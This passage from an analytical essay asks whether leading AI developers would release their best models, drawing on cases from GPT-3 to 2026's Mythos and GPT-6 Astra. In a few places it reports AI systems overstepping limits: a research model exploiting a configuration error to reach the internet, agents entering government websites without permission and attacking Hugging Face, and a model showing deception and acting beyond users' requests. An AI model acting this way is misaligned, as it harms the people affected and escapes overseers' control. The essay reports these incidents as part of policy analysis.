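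None of these laws requires a developer to release its best model. Gan describes a proposal that comes closer, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It would reserve minimum shares of a developer's computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, which would prevent a leader from giving nearly all its chips to capability research. It would not by itself sustain iterative deployment, because the developer could still serve customers an old model. To prevent that, the law would also have to limit how far public models could fall behind private ones.

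A government could also end competition by merging the leading developers into a national project or taking control of the leader. Taxpayers would then pay for the computing power, so the project would not need customers or shareholders. People harmed by its models might find it harder to sue. The financial reasons to release would largely disappear, while officials would have strong reasons to prevent copying and theft.

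In principle, a government is closer than a company to the planner in the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, since it is supposed to weigh everyone's benefits and losses. It could release a model at a loss if the country would learn enough from the release. But a government project created to stay ahead of another state would still have a rival, and that rivalry would discourage release, because officials would worry more about giving the other state something to copy than about losing customers to it.

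Such a project might still offer the public a weaker version. The US military did this with GPS. For years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. Civilians still benefited a great deal from the weaker signal. A weaker AI model could benefit them just as much, but using it would not prepare them for the one the government had kept.

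## What developers have done when they were ahead

Several AI developers have finished a model that nobody else could match, then had to decide when to release it and to whom. None had a clearly secure lead, because all of them knew that rivals were working on something similar. Their decisions are still the closest available test of what a secure leader would do. If competition determines when developers release models, we would expect them to have waited longer when they were further ahead, and to have stopped waiting when a rival appeared.

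### Four early cases

| Model | Lead | Delay | Reason given at the time | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | About 14 months | 17 months behind a waiting list, June 2020 to November 2021 | Possible misuse | Better safeguards, according to OpenAI |
| LaMDA (Google) | About 18 months as a chatbot | 22 months, May 2021 to March 2023 | False or offensive answers, and damage to Google's reputation | ChatGPT's success |
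| First Claude (Anthropic) | At least six months | Nine months to a year, spring 2022 to March 2023 | Safety research came first, and Anthropic did not want to speed up the field | Public models had nearly caught up |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About a year from its release | Seven months, August 2022 to March 2023 | Safety testing | OpenAI finished its tests |

These leads are rough estimates made in hindsight. Each lead is counted until another company offered the public something comparable, and the developers could only guess at the time how long that would take.

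OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, its best model, within weeks of describing it in a research paper, when no other company offered anything like it. This counts against the stronger competition view, that a developer releases its best work only because someone else would soon release something similar. But OpenAI kept a waiting list for 17 months. In August 2021 an Israeli company, AI21 Labs, opened a model of similar size to anyone who signed up, and OpenAI dropped its list three months later. The timing is consistent with both OpenAI's explanation that its safeguards had improved and a response to the new rival. GPT-3 could do little of OpenAI's own research, so the company had no strong reason to keep it private.

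In the safety document released with GPT-4, OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it feared a race that would lower safety standards. It had also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI decided against waiting longer. By the launch, some of the public had already been using a version of the model for five weeks through Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

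OpenAI could probably have followed the forecasters' suggestion and stayed ahead, since its rivals needed about another year to match GPT-4. OpenAI didn't know this in March 2023, when Google was about to release its own chatbot. The case fits OpenAI's account of itself fairly well, because the company used its lead for testing and then released its best model. It also fits the milder view of competition, that rivals only make companies release models sooner.

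Google's LaMDA is the clearest example of a rival ending a delay. Google demonstrated the model in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting outsiders try LaMDA, but only in an app that limited it to a few narrow tasks. By then, two of the model's creators had left to found a chatbot company. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's. Ten weeks after ChatGPT launched, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google still had not solved the problem of false answers, and Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement.

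However, Google had an unusual reason to wait. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a good chatbot might replace search, so the replacement effect was strong. It had also never promised to release AI in steps. LaMDA is therefore better evidence of how a leader may behave when it has an older business to protect than when it mainly sells access to models.

Anthropic referred directly to its lead when it explained why it had held back the first version of Claude. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's launch, the company wrote that it had trained this version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It had since begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". Just before that, Anthropic explained that it generally doesn't publish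 capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. It didn't claim there that Claude had become safer while it waited.

This is close to the reverse of iterative deployment. OpenAI's policy is to show the public each new level of capability early, while Anthropic waited until the public had already seen most of the new capability in other companies' models. A developer with a secure lead that followed the same reasoning might never release its best model, since the gap between that model and what the public had seen would not shrink until a rival caught up or the developer released something itself. Even if the developer held back to avoid speeding up a race, the public would be no better prepared than if it had done so for selfish reasons.

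Anthropic did not keep to that approach. In *Core views*, it describes balancing the danger of accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology against the danger of falling so far behind that its safety research loses relevance. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and the post complains that the company described it and later models as advancing the frontier without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Even if the leaders gave no such assurance, Anthropic's handling of the first Claude is poor evidence of what it would do with a lead today.

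### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 a mistake in Anthropic's website software exposed a draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models until then.

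*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, the first it had released for a model it wasn't selling.

Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's previous best model, the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Mythos scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, so it failed on about a third as many problems. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It also quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, as saying Mythos could find tens of thousands. Anthropic's announcement mentions thousands of serious flaws.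 These counts are a cruder measure than the test scores because they depend on how long somebody runs the search.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In 83.1% of cases, Mythos reproduced a flaw and built a working exploit for it on the first attempt.

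The size of Anthropic's lead over its rivals is less clear. Graham expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months. Anthropic would have made a few release decisions in even six months, so a company that fully believed this estimate could have thought its lead nearly secure. But on the day of the announcement, Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI groups its jump in hacking ability with that of Mythos. In hacking, the skill that worried Anthropic most, its lead over its closest competitor may have lasted only weeks.

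Anthropic planned from the start to release models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to test and refine new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. OpenAI says it learns from release in much the same way, but Anthropic would use a weaker model to prepare safeguards for a stronger one it had already built.

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for trusted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. When somebody asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this to block some legitimate work at first. It told Fortune that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without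 switching to Opus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Mythos 5 has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The company was working on a way to admit more vetted users but gave no date. Restricted access began as an emergency measure but became a permanent arrangement in October, when Anthropic opened three tiers of access for qualified security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

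Fable 5 was partly a general release and partly a gated one. The public received a model that was better at programming, office work and long tasks than any Anthropic had sold before, but only vetted users received its full hacking ability. A school or an accounting firm could learn what the model meant for its work, as iterative deployment requires, but a small company trying to defend itself against hackers had to apply for access or rely on what others published.

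### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic's stated reason was danger, and outside experts largely agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". Stamos thought open-weight models would match the best closed ones at finding flaws in about six months. His forecast was roughly right, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks in August. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel also fixed the flaws Anthropic described, so those flaws were almost certainly real.

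OpenAI's behaviour is further evidence that the danger mattered in Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. OpenAI planned to offer its similar model only to a small set of companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and by June it was giving unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos mainly because it was far enough ahead to wait without losing much, its closest rival, which lacked that lead, should have rushed to sell the same ability to everyone. But OpenAI may have restricted access for other reasons, such as copying a policy that had won Anthropic praise or avoiding trouble with the government.

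Cost may also have played a part. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing's participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview (a token is a piece of text about as long as a word). That was five times the price of Opus 4.8 and two and a half times the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charged in June for Fable 5 and Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5. If prices roughly follow costs, Anthropic may have needed a cheaper version before it could serve everyone.

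The scale of Glasswing also suggests this. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, which would buy at most four trillion tokens of Mythos Preview. Platformer relays a report that Meta's employees had used more than 60 trillion tokens in a recent month. Serving a few dozen organisations took far less computing power than a general release would have. But computing power can't explain why Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering questions about hacking, since those answers take no more of it to produce than any others.

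Publicity is harder to assess as a motive. Critics have long suspected that AI companies call their products dangerous to make them sound impressive, and the restricted launch drew enormous attention, though that attention began with a leak. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that it chose the restricted launch after feedback from an even smaller group of early users. If so, Anthropic gave up less than it might appear, because it wasn't cancelling a launch. It could also have wanted good publicity while sincerely fearing what the model could do.

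The remaining explanation is that Anthropic could wait because its older models were selling so well. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Nobody outside the trusted group could buy a Mythos-class model for most of that quarter. Anthropic may have lost sales by waiting, but it still outsold its main rival with a product that was no longer its best.

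This supports the expectation that a developer without rivals would keep selling an older model while holding back a better one, but it doesn't show for how long. Anthropic waited nine weeks, although Graham had estimated that others would take at least six months to release something similar. Waiting longer would have let the Glasswing partners repair more software. Anthropic had promised a public report on the project's lessons within 90 days, and it released Fable 5 about four weeks before that deadline.

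Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market flotation, as Nolan points out. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company released it then because it felt more confident in its safeguards. A company about to sell shares has reason to get its best product on the market, but also to avoid a disaster caused by that product. The filing could therefore have either sped up or delayed the release, and the dates alone can't show which.

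Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, which led to the export controls three days after the launch. This is better evidence about whether the safeguards were ready, although no safeguard is perfect and a longer delay might not have exposed this hole. Public use, or at least use by outsiders with an interest in finding faults, revealed a problem that adversarial testing by Anthropic and its outside testers had apparently not fixed, which is what one would expect if OpenAI is right about learning from release.

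On balance, the Mythos case supports the view that a leader would release its best general model once it had safeguards, though more slowly than it would release a harmless one. Google had waited with LaMDA until a rival overtook it, but Anthropic released Fable 5 when, it said, the model outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's competing models on every benchmark. Safety and profit can't be separated as motives in this case, because Fable 5 was safer than an unrestricted Mythos and also sold for twice the price of Opus 4.8. The case is also weak evidence of what a developer with a secure lead would do, since OpenAI was close enough that a year's delay might have hurt Anthropic.

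### Holding back with rivals close behind

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed important work in the second half of 2026, when neither had a comfortable lead. Such delays should be rare if leading developers delay releases mainly because they are far enough ahead to wait.

OpenAI's first delay concerned the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer delaying a model over its possible hacking abilities.

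Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a second measure, which ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also reported. Liu writes that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of this work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said the pause would not stop a new model from arriving soon but would affect later releases. OpenAI also began monitoring this kind of training more closely, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

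OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, which means it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. It spent some time building the safeguards its written rules required and then released the model, which is how those rules are supposed to work.

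The second round of delays went further. Bloomberg reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers (cited in Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). About ten days later, without waiting for them, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The company had also disclosed cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

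Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

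During the pause OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Ray calls the decision a cancellation, while Beaumont calls it a delay. OpenAI skipped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision.

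This is an unusually direct example of a developer finding a fault in private and keeping it from the public. It counts against the claim that OpenAI will always release its newest model, and against the strictest version of the competition view, that a company with close rivals can't risk holding anything back.

Withholding a slightly better model probably cost OpenAI little immediate revenue, though, because the company already had more demand than it could serve. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and demand was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve computing power for existing ones. There is no sign that this was the reason for the delay, but it makes the delay weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to sacrifice income.

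OpenAI was also under pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, safety staff had left and former researchers were warning the public. It announced the GPT-6.1 decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Liu reports that some users suspected the August pause was marketing, or a convenient explanation for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether those users were right. One reason to doubt the marketing theory is that delaying future products was risky, because investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth and its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter.

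Before it had built its next model, Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that Anthropic had not suffered a security incident, and that Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require higher standards for the next generation than it could then meet. He adds that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay could use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

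Anthropic made other sacrifices alongside the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that its pause on general releases will last until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, and that some launches have slipped as a result. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. These moves suggest that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity, since it could have announced the delay without reassigning anyone.

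Postponing pretraining slows improvement in the capabilities of a developer's internal models, while the pause on general release may leave Anthropic's staff using models that its customers can't.

Some critics think delays on this scale are much too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If Lifland is right about the time required, no developer has yet had a long enough lead, however responsibly it used the time.

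### Did bigger leads bring longer delays?

| Decision in 2026 | Position of the developer | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos-class models | Ahead, by its own estimate for at least six months | 63 days from announcement to general release |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra | Close rival | 27 days from first warning to release |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Close rival | 11 days |
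| OpenAI skips GPT-6.1 Astra | Close rival | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Close rival | At least 42 days |

Anthropic's delay with Mythos was the longest of the five, but only by about two weeks. If a lead of six months or more had removed most of the disadvantage of waiting, Anthropic might have waited much longer than a company with a rival just behind it. It may have doubted its own estimate of its lead, or it may have needed about nine weeks to build the safeguards. The delays also aren't directly comparable, because skipping one version of a model while a similar one is on sale is a smaller step than keeping a whole new class of models from the public.

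Before the spring of 2023, developers that were ahead waited between seven and 22 months before giving the public wide access. In 2026, the delays that are known to have ended lasted between 11 days and nine weeks, although the models were far more dangerous. The first Claude and Mythos are the most comparable cases, because the same company held both back with an estimated or actual lead of at least six months. It kept the first Claude from the public for at least nine months, and Mythos for about two months after announcing it.

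Competition is an obvious explanation for the change, since ChatGPT had turned a research field into a market worth many billions of dollars, but experience and the need for money may also have contributed. By 2026 Anthropic had run public models for three years and had better testing tools and a large staff working on safeguards, all of which could shorten a delay without reducing the care taken. It also needed far more money for computing power than in 2022. A developer that lost its rivals would still have that experience and those expenses, so it would not necessarily return to the slower releases of 2021.

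GPT-3 and LaMDA also could not do much of their developers' research, so the delays in releasing them don't show what a company does when the chips serving customers could instead speed up its own work. Mythos is the first model that gave its developer a strong incentive to keep those chips for internal use, and Anthropic still sold a version of it. But that was a single decision, made with OpenAI close behind, so it is weak evidence of what a company with a secure lead would do with a still more useful model.

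The known cases are also a biased sample. Nearly all of these models eventually reached the public, which is partly why their histories are known. A strong model that its developer used privately and never mentioned would not appear in any table of delays. This has already happened in part. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Without the attack, people outside the company might never have heard of that model.
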